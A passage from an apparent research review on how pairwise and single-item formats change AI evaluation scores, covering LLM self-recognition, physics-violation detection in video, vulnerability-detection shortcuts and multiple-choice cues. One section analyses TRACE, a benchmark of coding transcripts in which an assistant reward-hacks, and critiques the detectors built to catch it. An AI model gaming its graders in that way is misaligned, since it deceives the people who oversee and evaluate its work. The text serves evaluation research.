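On average, some ability remains in both formats, and the gain of 6 points is not far from the predicted 2. But results vary widely between models. Qwen 3.0 80B gains 27 points, more than twice the 12.5-point limit for a model that uses its best threshold and scores each candidate independently in random pairs, so at least one of those conditions must fail. The model may use a bad threshold on single texts, or it may score an answer differently when the other one is present. The pairs also aren't random, since both answers respond to the same request. The shared request should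 cancel out some of the variation between topics, though far less than in a matched pair, because two models seldom word an answer the same way.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B score lower on pairs than on single texts. A bad single-text threshold can't explain this, because it would lower the single-text score instead. One possible cause is a preference for the first or second position, which lowers average accuracy over the two orders. The researchers specifically note that GPT-4.1's better single-text result on the chatbot requests has no clear explanation.

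The overall pattern held when the presentation of the texts changed. In one variant, the candidate answers replaced the model's earlier replies in the conversation instead of appearing inside the user's message. Average accuracy against an equally rated writer was again 60% in pairs and 52% on single texts.

Models with equal Arena ratings can still give answers of unequal quality, because the ratings average over many kinds of request. A model can be better than its rating at summaries and worse at code. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for correctness or length, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from those cues.

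### Why earlier studies disagreed

Papers from 2024 and 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether LLMs can recognise their own text, and St. Amand and colleagues argue that differences in test design explain much of the disagreement. Laine and colleagues (2024) paired each model's text with a human's, and several models beat chance at identifying their own. Davidson and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick their own answer from several, and found that they mostly chose the answer they thought was best. Bai and colleagues (2025) showed ten leading models one text at a time. Most did little better than chance, and they tended to credit text to well-known model families regardless of who wrote it.

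In an early paper that used both formats, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles, then tested whether each model could recognise its own summaries. When shown pairs, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those by people and the other two models. When shown one summary at a time, all three models had lower recognition scores, and only GPT-4 still showed any real ability.

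The reason seems to be partly a threshold problem. GPT-4 almost never accepted a summary as its own, even when it had written it, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 accepted too many. These models are long out of date, but Dong and colleagues found the same contrast between models that call a tool too rarely and models that call one too often.

However, Panickssery and colleagues removed much of this bias from their single-text scores. They divided the model's confidence that it had written its own summary by the sum of its confidences for that summary and the other one. If GPT-4 gave 10% to its own summary and 5% to a rival's, it would answer "no" for both, but its score for the pair would be 0.67. The single-text scores therefore compare two separate judgments. They were still well below the side-by-side scores, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

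However, the calculation favours models that rarely accept a text over models that usually do. A model that gives 95% to its own summary and 90% to the rival's has the same difference in log-odds as GPT-4 in the example above, but scores only 0.51. The calculation may therefore exaggerate GPT-4's lead on single texts.

These models' side-by-side choices were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. The paper averages over both orders.

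Format can't account for all of the disagreement between the papers, because they also differed in subject matter and in whose writing the models had to tell from their own. All three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. A paired test using human writing differs from a single-text test using other LLMs' writing in both the format and the source of the other text.

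### Finding reward hacking in groups of transcripts

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked, without doing the task properly. Developers want other models to detect this automatically. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts of coding sessions for testing such detectors. The coding assistant hacks its reward in 268 of them, and the other 249 are benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

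The detector received transcripts singly or in groups of five or ten and classified each one. GPT-5.2, the best model in the test, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on grouped ones. The paper concludes that detection works better when the detector can compare transcripts.

This differs from a pairwise choice because the detector isn't told how many transcripts in the group contain a hack. It can flag all of them or none, so it still needs a threshold.

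The transcripts within each group also weren't matched. Deshpande and colleagues took the idea of grouping from a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at one task and a program scores each attempt. But the model that wrote the TRACE transcripts had instructions to invent a new setting each time, and the researchers formed groups by shuffling the results. The transcripts in a group therefore apparently come from unrelated tasks, perhaps one involving a payment system and another a robot's sensors. The second transcript can't serve as a corrected version of the first, and the two share little variation that a comparison could cancel out. At most, the second transcript shows the detector roughly what ordinary coding sessions look like.

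The detection percentages are macro F1 scores, not shares of hacks caught, although the paper says at one point that GPT-5.2 detects 63% of all hacks. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with hacked transcripts as the positive class and the other with benign transcripts as the positive class. If half of the transcripts are benign and a model never raises a false alarm, a macro F1 of 45% means it catches 12% of the hacks, and 63% means it catches 34%.

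The score also depends on the share of benign transcripts, which the researchers set at 25%, 50% or 90%. Here is what a detector would get without reading anything:

| Strategy | 25% benign | 50% benign | 90% benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| Flag everything | 43% | 33% | 9% |
| Toss a coin for each transcript | 47% | 50% | 40% |

A change in the share of benign transcripts can alone raise a cautious detector's score by 27 points. Deshpande and colleagues don't state the group size or benign share behind the 63%, so part of the rise from 45% could come from the benign share if it differed between the two conditions. On a balanced set, 45% is worse than chance. GPT-5.2 may still have found useful evidence in the transcripts, since a detector with such evidence and a very strict threshold can easily score that low.

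The paper's results on group size and benign share use a second measure, whether the detector identified the right type of hack. This score improved sharply from single transcripts to groups of five, but little more with groups of ten. It also rose with the benign share for every model. This fits the idea that a hack is easier to spot among normal sessions, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in plain detection comes from this effect.

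### Claude Opus 4.5's strict threshold

Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest gain, 34 points, when it saw transcripts in groups of ten instead of one at a time. On single transcripts, it had perfect precision but missed most of the hacks.

A lower threshold for flagging hacks could produce a jump of that size even if the model were no better at telling the transcripts apart. Suppose a detector has a d′ of 1.5 and half of the transcripts are benign. With its threshold three standard deviations above the benign average, it catches 7% of hacks, flags almost no benign transcripts, and has a macro F1 of 40%. If the threshold moves to the midpoint between the benign and hack averages, the detector catches 77% of hacks and flags 23% of benign transcripts, and its macro F1 rises 37 points to 77%.

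The paper's detection prompt gives some reason to think that this happened. It tells the model that it is looking at several transcripts and should compare them to find "outliers exhibiting reward hacking". This wording could suggest that at least one transcript contains a hack, so the model may flag the most suspicious one even if it would have cleared that transcript alone. The paper gives no other detection prompt. If the researchers used the same one for single transcripts, they told the model to compare several transcripts when it had only one.

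The paper reports Claude Opus 4.5's precision only for single transcripts, where it was perfect. Its precision in groups would help explain why it caught many more hacks there. If precision stayed perfect, the model must have become better at separating the two classes. If the model began to raise false alarms, a lower threshold could explain some or all of the gain.

The 34 points are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 had the best detection score, at 63%, so a 34-point rise in detection would have started at 29% or lower. On a balanced set, a model scores 33% by labeling every transcript hack-free. Either most of the transcripts in that test contained hacks, or the 34 points refer to the measure for the type of hack.

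A contrastive shortcut is also possible. The writing instructions for benign transcripts required relative file paths, while those for hacked transcripts asked for "real" ones. Any difference that survived the researchers' later clean-up would be easier to notice in a group of transcripts than in a single one. Nobody has shown that the detectors used such a cue, but the different instructions make it worth checking.

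TRACE shows that models score higher when they see several transcripts, but it gives much weaker support to the paper's explanation that comparison lets them detect patterns they could not see in a single transcript.

### Impossible events in videos

Tests of intuitive physics come closest to isolating the effect of matching. IntPhys is a set of computer-generated videos in which, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out or vanishes. Each impossible video is paired with a possible one that is identical except for the event that breaks the laws of physics. The videos test three principles: objects keep existing when out of sight (object permanence), keep their shape (shape constancy), and move along unbroken paths (continuity).

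In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that learned to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts an internal summary of the missing part rather than its pixels. The researchers had it predict what would come next in each test video and measured how far off the prediction was. They call this error "surprise", and an impossible event should cause more of it.

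V-JEPA processes one video at a time, even in the pairwise test. For that test, the researchers calculated a surprise score for each video and checked whether the impossible video in each pair scored higher. For single videos, they reported one minus the AUC, which is the error rate on random pairs. Neither figure uses a threshold. They differ only in whether a video is compared with its matched partner or with any video of the other class.

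These are the error rates on the test set, which has 3,600 videos for each principle. The researchers summarised surprise over a video in two ways, by its average and by its highest value. The human figures come from an earlier study.

| Error rate | Object permanence | Shape constancy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, average surprise, pairs | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| V-JEPA, average surprise, single videos | 38.3% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
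| V-JEPA, highest surprise, pairs | 4.4% | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| V-JEPA, highest surprise, single videos | 19.2% | 21.9% | 29.7% |
| People, pairs | 12.5% | 14.5% | 30.0% |
| People, single videos | 24.0% | 26.0% | 38.0% |

With average surprise, V-JEPA is almost perfect on matched pairs but wrong nearly 40% of the time on single videos. It appears far better than people on the pairs. On single videos, it is clearly worse than people on object permanence and shape constancy, and about level with them on continuity. Both formats use the same videos, model and surprise scores, and a bad threshold can't explain the gap.

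Which score works better depends on the format. Average surprise works better on pairs, while highest surprise gives about half as many errors on single videos for two of the three principles. A developer who tuned the method on pairs would pick the wrong score for single videos.

Pairs can also hide differences between models. On object permanence, a smaller version of V-JEPA had an error rate of 1.4% on pairs scored by average surprise, close to the larger version's 0.3%. On single videos scored by highest surprise, the smaller version's error rate was 40% and the larger version's was 19%.

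### Why general difficulty matters

The average surprise of a video depends on everything in it that is hard to predict. Many moving objects, or an object entering from outside the picture, produce more prediction errors than a ball rolling across an empty floor. An impossible event adds to the total, but the total comes mostly from the rest of the scene. Comparing the two videos in a matched pair cancels out the scene's contribution. On a single video, the score can identify an impossible event only if it is roughly independent of how hard the scene is to predict. Otherwise, a busy possible video will get a higher surprise score than a simple impossible one.

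Garrido and colleagues give enough detail on a smaller set of videos to estimate the correlation in surprise between the two videos in a pair. For object permanence, impossible videos had an average surprise only 0.0078 higher than their possible partners. The standard deviation between videos was about 0.014, nearly twice that difference, while the standard deviation of the difference within pairs was 0.0063. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.93, close to the 0.94 in the previous section's invented example.

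They also imply a d′ of about 0.56 on single videos, which gives an error rate of 35% on random pairs under the normal-distribution formula. That is close to the 38% in the table, even though the table comes from a larger set. For matched pairs, the same formula gives 11%, far more errors than V-JEPA made, probably because the differences aren't normally distributed. An impossible event nearly always adds some surprise, but the amount varies a lot from one scene to another.

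The effect of difficulty also shows up in the continuity results. The error rate for single videos, using average surprise, was 28% when the event was visible and 31% when it happened behind a screen, but it rose to 37% when the researchers pooled the two kinds. Pooling adds comparisons between visible and hidden events, and these scenes probably have different levels of surprise to begin with.

Highest surprise reduces the problem because it uses only the most unexpected moment in the video. If that moment is the impossible event, how busy the rest of the video is matters less. But it also discards information that would help in a matched comparison, such as a small increase in surprise that lasts several seconds.

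### When matching does not help

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) found a case where the assumption behind a matched comparison, that the impossible event is what raises the score, is false. They made videos of a ball above either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or fell past it. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening, while falling is the reverse.

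V-JEPA 2, a later version of the model, had a higher average prediction error when the ball stopped, both over the opening and on the platform. Over the opening, the impossible video correctly gets the higher error. On the platform, the normal video gets it, so a matched comparison would tend to pick the wrong video as impossible. Someone who tested only the opening would conclude that the model understands support, when its error was following the ball's motion.

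The researchers also classified single videos with one fixed threshold, chosen on separate scenes. Balanced accuracy was 54%, the average of 81% over the opening and 27% on the platform. About 69% of the normal videos triggered a false alarm, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform as it should.

In other tests, Hristov and colleagues found that prediction error depends on features unrelated to physical laws. Repeating one still frame for a whole clip gave a higher average error than the original moving clip, while changing the colours throughout the clip lowered the error. A matched comparison controls for such features if both videos share them, but a test on single videos does not.

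A benchmark can control for a model's bias toward one kind of motion by using sets of four videos, in which each outcome appears once where it is possible and once where it is impossible. A model that always assigns higher surprise to an object stopping then gets one pair right and the other wrong, and scores 50%. IntPhys uses this design, so such a bias alone can't explain V-JEPA's near-perfect pairwise score on it.

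### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) kept the sets of four but made the scenes much more realistic, with moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The main part has 1,012 videos. V-JEPA, which had scored 98% on a public part of IntPhys, fell to 54%. V-JEPA 2 did best of the models that predict video, at 58%. These scores date from 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

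For these models, pairwise accuracy was sometimes slightly above chance, while accuracy on single videos was even closer to 50%. The theory predicts a small gap like this for models with almost no relevant evidence, because subtracting the shared scene helps only if the event changes the score. In the harder scenes, it often didn't. In one example, V-JEPA's surprise score was no higher when an object failed to reappear after a long time out of sight.

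Bordes and colleagues put all their main results in one table, where the best LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56% and people scored 96%. The LLMs and the people judged one video at a time. The predictive models' scores appear to come from matched pairs, so V-JEPA 2's two-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't show that it is better at the same task. People's lead over the predictive models is more impressive because people had the harder format. The models also benefited from a search over settings, since the table gives each one's best result from about a dozen runs.

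LLMs don't automatically benefit from the pairwise format. Garrido and colleagues showed two LLMs both videos from an IntPhys pair and told them that exactly one was impossible. Both models did little better than chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to choose in 10% to 15% of cases, for example by answering that both videos were plausible, despite having been told that one wasn't.

### Separating the causes

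Running one task in both formats can show whether a given model scores higher with pairwise framing, and by how much. It usually can't identify the cause, because several things change along with the format.

| Test | Does the model see other items? | What does it know about the number of positives? | Does it stop needing a threshold? | Are the items matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Yes | Exactly one in each pair | Yes | Same request, different wording |
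| TRACE | Yes | Nothing definite, but the prompt mentions outliers | No | Apparently not |
| V-JEPA on IntPhys | No | Nothing | Neither figure uses one | Yes, except for the event |

Only the V-JEPA results come from changing one thing at a time, so their gap of almost 40 points can be attributed to matching. The large gain for Qwen 3.0 80B in self-recognition could come from a bad threshold on single texts, from seeing the rival answer, or from both. A third condition, in which the model scores each text alone and the scores are then compared within each pair, would help separate these explanations. If most of the gain appeared in this condition, the model would not have needed to see the texts together. If the gain appeared only when the model saw both texts, the threshold could not be the main cause.

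## Audits of cues that exist only in comparison

Seeing both candidates can help a model for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Test designers often make one candidate by editing the other, and the edit can leave a trace. For example, a repaired function tends to be slightly longer than the faulty one, and an altered sentence may read less naturally than the original. A trace that gives away the answer is a contrastive shortcut.

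The trace is often nearly useless in a single item because items differ so much in other ways. Suppose that security fixes lengthen functions by about 5%, and that the lengths of different functions commonly differ by a factor of two or more. A 60-line function could be a repaired version of a 57-line one or an unmodified function. But a model that sees the 57-line and 60-line versions together can reasonably pick the shorter one as vulnerable. In the earlier formulas, the shared variation is large and the class effect is small. If the fix shifts length by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the best length threshold classifies only 51% of single functions correctly, but picking the shorter function in a pair is correct whenever the fix added code.

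To audit a test for shortcuts, researchers try to pass it with a method that can't have the relevant ability, such as counting characters. They can also remove a cue, for example by equalising lengths, and see how far scores fall.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Many vulnerabilities in C and C++ code come from a missing check, such as whether an index lies within an array, and the fix adds that check. In a sample of 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that the patched function was longer 87.5% of the time. Someone who always picks the shorter function as the vulnerable one would score 87.5% without reading any code. Six LLMs judged the same functions one at a time. When the researchers compared each model's verdicts within pairs and counted ties as half correct, the models scored 50% to 57%.

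The paper also gives 91% for the length rule, which is very successful on either figure, but doesn't explain the difference. Ties can't account for it, because the 87.5% and the 125 pairs in which the vulnerable function was longer make up the whole sample. Cichoń and Dmitruk may have measured length in two ways, such as in characters and in tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes).

The researchers needed the length rule to interpret another result. To test whether LLMs hold information about vulnerabilities that doesn't show in their answers, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. For comparison, they trained another classifier only on tf-idf features, which are counts of the names and symbols in the code, with more weight given to rare ones. Both classifiers had to score the vulnerable function above its patched version,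 on software projects that were not in their training data.

| Pairs | Number | Probe, range over 67 models | Word frequencies | Picking the shorter function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% | 87.5% or 91% |
| Lengths within 5% of each other | 564 | 72–83% (median 78%) | 64% | at least 78% (see below) |
| Lengths 5–20% apart | 319 | 80–89% | 85% | not given |
| Lengths further apart | 117 | about 85% | about 85% | not given |
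| Fix removed code | 125 | 41–64% (median 55%) | 45% | 0% |

On the full sample, every probe did worse than the length rule, so a score of 80% on that sample isn't evidence that a probe uses anything beyond length. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore rely on the pairs of nearly equal length, where the probe's median score was 78% and word frequencies scored 64%. They put the length rule at 50% on these pairs and conclude that the probe uses content that length doesn't explain.

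Their own counts imply a much higher figure for the length rule. If only 125 of the 1,000 pairs have a longer vulnerable function, then at least 439 of the 564 nearly equal pairs still have a longer patched function. Picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would score at least 78%, the same as the median probe. Keeping lengths within 5% shrinks the difference, but the patched function is still longer in most pairs.

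The pairs in which the fix removed code are better evidence. The length rule gets all of these wrong, so a probe that only measured length would score close to zero. The median probe scored 55%, so it must also respond to something else. But a probe that detected vulnerabilities should do about as well on these pairs as on the others, and the median probe fell to roughly chance. Most likely, the probe responds to the kind of code that fixes add, which is also the explanation Cichoń and Dmitruk give.

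A model that sees two versions of a function might notice that only one has a bounds check and pick the other as vulnerable. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the claim being tested. It is reasonable if the claim is that the model can tell which of two versions is safer. But to find the vulnerability in a single function, a model has to notice that a check is missing without a second version to show where it belongs. A high pairwise score that depends on spotting the added check would be little evidence that the model can do this.

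No LLM in these experiments saw two functions in one prompt, so the results show which cues a side-by-side test would offer, but not whether LLMs would use them.

### Length in self-recognition

Length has also affected tests of whether LLMs recognise their own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, gave the model pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. They used two sets of news summaries, one of answers about Wikipedia articles, and one of continuations of other documents. The model could tell its own texts from human ones in all four sets, and from other LLMs' texts in all but the continuations.

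The researchers were surprised that the model did so well and looked for a reason. The model's texts were longer than the human ones in three of the four sets, and often longer than other LLMs' texts, and the model was using length to choose. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same number of characters, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models. It could still tell them from human texts, though mostly less well. The exception was the Wikipedia answers, where the human texts had been longer, so choosing by length had lowered the model's score and trimming raised it.

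The base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, made the opposite mistake of treating the longer text as someone else's, and it did worse on the untrimmed news summaries than on the trimmed ones. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that it detected the difference in length but linked it to the wrong author. The chat model may have learned in training that it tends to write at length. If so, its use of length was a crude form of self-knowledge, and trimming the texts hid some of the ability the test was meant to measure.

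That ability would still be narrow because it works only against authors who write less. It could explain some of the accuracy that remained between equally rated models in the previous section.

Ackerman and Panickssery also gave the model trimmed texts one at a time and compared how likely it was to claim each one as its own. It gave its own text the higher probability in 57% and 61% of cases for the two sets of news summaries, 52% for the Wikipedia answers and 66% for the continuations. The base model scored about 50% on all four. These scores don't depend on a threshold or on the model seeing which text is longer, so they are better evidence that it recognizes its own writing to a modest degree.

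### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice tests can have the same weakness. The right answer usually comes from a textbook, an exam or an expert, while someone has to invent the wrong ones, and the two processes can leave different traces. An audit can check for this by hiding the question and measuring how often a classifier still picks the right option.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small LLM, Qwen3-4B, to do this. If a test had its own training questions, they trained on those. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half.

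| Test | Random guess | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, with more options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |

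Adding wrong options doesn't necessarily make a test safer from such cues. MMLU-Pro has ten options to MMLU's four, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of the additional ones, and the classifier beat random guessing by 31 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14 on MMLU. Wrong options written by an LLM may share a style that a classifier can learn.

GoldenSwag shows how hard it can be to remove a shortcut. Its designers kept only HellaSwag items that seemed less affected by such problems, and LLMs did worse on those items when given only the options. But after training, the classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag than on the full test. The filtering had removed the cues that LLMs could use without training on the task, but left others that a classifier could learn.

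### The odd one out

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people to repeat common myths, shows that changing a test's format can create a shortcut in existing items. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) describe a problem with their own test, which they had designed for written answers. They had collected many reference answers that were paraphrases of each other, and then added a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. In the original form of this version, a tester calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and took the most probable one as its choice.

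Other researchers later began to show models all the answers at once. If several wrong answers to a question about a superstition are different ways of saying that it is true, a model can pick the correct answer as the odd one out without knowing anything about the superstition. It can't do this when it scores each answer without seeing the rest.

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner showed that a simple decision tree could score up to 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with the question hidden, compared with 17% to 20% for random guessing. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers only the best correct answer and the best incorrect one, since neither of two answers can be the odd one out. Other researchers switched to this version, including in *DISCO* (2025) and *Truth Neurons* (2025).

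But Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 83% on the two-option version. To compare this with the decision tree's 79.6% on five options, suppose that each method detects the right answer to some share of questions and guesses the rest. The classifier would then detect the answer to 66% of questions, and the decision tree about 75%. The revision may therefore have removed only a small part of the problem, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because a trained LLM is a more powerful tool than a decision tree.

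One remaining cue is an opening negation such as "No". According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones. Picking the answer that opens with a negation, and guessing when both or neither do, would score 59.5% on pairs. The cue works just as well without a comparison, since calling a single answer true if it opens with a negation, and false otherwise, also gives a balanced accuracy of 59.5%. Switching to single answers would therefore remove the odd-one-out shortcut but not this cue.

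### What options-only scores mean

Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 83% without seeing the question, but it was trained on the right answers to do this, so the score doesn't show that 83% of an LLM's correct answers come from shortcuts. Given only MMLU-Pro's answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% before such training and 41% after it. They also note that an LLM doesn't necessarily use these cues when it can see the question.

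A more direct estimate of the options' effect used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems. Qwen2.5-7B answered each problem with and without multiple-choice options. Its multiple-choice results poorly predicted whether it could solve a problem without options. Agreement between the two was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 85% of the disagreements were problems it got right only with options.

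Not all of these were due to shortcuts in the sense used here. Some were lucky guesses, and in other cases the model may have checked each option against the problem, which takes some mathematics but is often easier than finding the answer. The comparison measures everything the options contribute, while an options-only test measures only the part that requires no knowledge of the question.

### BrainBench

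It is harder to say whether shortcuts explain the results on BrainBench, a test of whether LLMs can predict the outcomes of neuroscience experiments. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the result in each one, for instance by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, and left the background and methods unchanged. Fifteen LLMs chose the real abstract over the altered one 81.4% of the time on average, while 171 human experts did so 63.4% of the time. Counting only answers from experts in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%.

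People saw both versions side by side, but the LLMs read each one separately. The researchers measured each version's perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts the text, and treated the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. So the 81.4% score, like V-JEPA's surprise scores for matched videos, doesn't show that these models could tell from one abstract whether its result was false.

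Perplexity is also sensitive to edits that make a text less natural or less consistent. An editor might change "increases" to "decreases" and overlook a later sentence that mentions "this increase". When Luo and colleagues used GPT-4 to make further items, they instructed it to leave nothing elsewhere in the abstract that would reveal the original wording, and listed common mistakes, such as edits that contradict the conclusion. Human experts and GPT-4 then checked the items.

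Luo and colleagues also tested the models on single sentences that contained an altered result, without the rest of the abstract. The models did much worse. This rules out odd wording in the altered sentences as the main reason the models had succeeded, since that wording would still be there in the sentence alone. The researchers conclude that the models combine the result with information about the background and methods.

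Removing the rest of the abstract doesn't show what kind of information the model was getting from it. The model might rate a result as more likely because of the methods, which would be a real prediction, or it might detect that the result doesn't fit a leftover phrase in the conclusion. The test removes both kinds of evidence at once.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the result sentences in each abstract with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models did worse than with the proper context but better than with no context. So some of the benefit comes from surrounding the result with any neuroscience text, even from a different study.

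Another analysis by Luo and colleagues comes closer to separating prediction from leftover clues. It looked at which version a model favoured at the first altered word, before any later sentence could give the answer away. For more than half of the abstracts, the model favoured the original both at that point and at the end. This is only weak evidence of prediction, because random guessing would pick the original at the first altered word half the time. For some other abstracts, the model favoured the altered version at first but switched to the original as it read on. Further results may have helped it in those cases, but inconsistencies may have helped too.

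Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which can't have included abstracts from 2023. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the human experts, and the largest scored 72%.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained the same kind of model on text with its characters in reverse order. These models did as well as the ordinary ones. In principle, a text has the same probability whether it is calculated from the beginning or the end, which makes the result less surprising. Luo and colleagues conclude that LLMs can learn predictive patterns from almost any structured input. That is compatible with either explanation of the BrainBench scores, since the patterns could link methods to results or natural wording to real abstracts.

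The LLMs also agreed with each other about which items were easy (an average correlation of 0.75), but hardly at all with the human experts (0.15). The models may have drawn on more of the literature than any person can read, or on a cue that people don't notice.

LLMs also beat the experts on 100 items that GPT-4 had edited, which is evidence against a cue that comes only from the human editors. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the LLMs' lead was smaller on these items. Human and machine edits could still share a cue. Researchers could test for this by having editors reword the true result as well, so that both versions contain an edited sentence.

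LLMs had no such lead in *SciPredict* (2026), a later test of predicting experimental results, where leading models scored 14% to 26% and human experts about 20%. Random guessing between BrainBench's two abstracts would score 50%, so the tasks must differ considerably, and the contrast doesn't prove that BrainBench's format caused its high scores. But it does suggest that the LLMs' 18-point lead on BrainBench may not carry over to other ways of predicting results.

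### Showing that a model uses a cue

An audit can show that a cue is available, but a model may not use even a very good one. In the set of continuations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so the model could have recognised its own writing by perplexity. But the difference in perplexity had almost no correlation with the model's choices (−0.04), and Ackerman and Panickssery found that in most cases it would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

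To show that a model uses a cue, researchers need to vary the cue while keeping everything else the same. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) did something close to this when they asked ten LLMs, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten kinds of quantity, including mountain heights and city populations. The researchers also asked the models for each number separately.

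Comparing the two numbers a model gave produced the right answer substantially more often than asking it to choose between the two names. In this case, the pairwise question lowered the score. The models often encoded the information needed for the comparison but didn't use it when choosing.

The researchers suspected that the model's answers also depended on which name came first, which was more famous, and which was more closely associated with words like "longest". Fame and size tend to go together, so a model that picks the more famous mountain will often be right. To separate these influences, they selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, in every combination with the other cues and with the model's own numbers.

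Of the three cues, order had the largest effect in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. When fame favored the correct answer, it raised the chance of a correct choice by roughly 10% to 25% in relative terms, and word associations raised it by 5% to 15%. In the largest models, having the right numbers raised it by about 50%. Those models also relied on their numbers more when the numbers were accurate, but the smallest models did not. Allowing the Qwen3 models to reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points but didn't make their choices fully consistent with their numbers.

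The evidence is strongest for order, because Lehmann and colleagues asked every question in both orders and changed nothing else. They couldn't change how famous a mountain was, so they could only choose a balanced set of mountains, and the famous ones might differ from the obscure ones in some way the researchers didn't measure.

Another approach is to change the model's activations. Ackerman and Panickssery identified a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations related to claiming a text as its own. Removing this direction just before the model answered cut its claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30% but didn't change its answers to unrelated questions, so the model uses the direction when it answers. However, the claims fell regardless of who had written the text, and a higher threshold for claiming authorship would have the same effect.

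Researchers have to measure accuracy to find out whether a cue helps a model discriminate. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the direction from the texts themselves, the model became less confident in the right answer in 53% of pairs from one set and 56% from another. If removing it had no effect, the figure would be about 50%, and only the 56% result was statistically significant, so the direction seems to contribute only a little to telling the texts apart. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't run an equivalent test on the direction their probe found in vulnerable code.

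Editing the test items is simpler and works on any model. A tester who suspects that an LLM picks the shorter function as the vulnerable one could add comments or unused variables to the vulnerable function in every pair until it is longer than the patched one. An LLM that reads the code should make the same choices, while one that relies on length should switch to the patched function.

We can estimate how much the LLM relies on length from the size of the drop. Suppose its accuracy falls from 90% to 55%, and in each pair it either follows length or reads the code. Following length is right 87.5% of the time on the original pairs and never on the padded ones. The 35-point drop then implies that the LLM follows length in 40% of pairs (35 / 87.5). In the other 60%, where it reads the code, it is right about 92% of the time.

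Padding could also distract an LLM that does read the code. To check for this, the tester can add the same padding to both functions, so that the patched one is still longer in the same pairs as before. If accuracy falls here too, distraction is causing at least some of the drop.

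## Single judgments rescored in pairs

A model that judges one function at a time can't use shortcuts that depend on comparing two versions, such as checking which is longer. Pair-level scoring still presents each function separately and pairs the judgments only when they are scored. The model gets credit for a pair when it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one.

The other three outcomes are different kinds of failure. A model that flags both versions may be over-cautious, or it may be reacting to risky-looking code that the versions share. A model that clears both has missed the vulnerability. In a reversed pair, the model clears the vulnerable version and flags the repaired one.

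### What a model scores without reading

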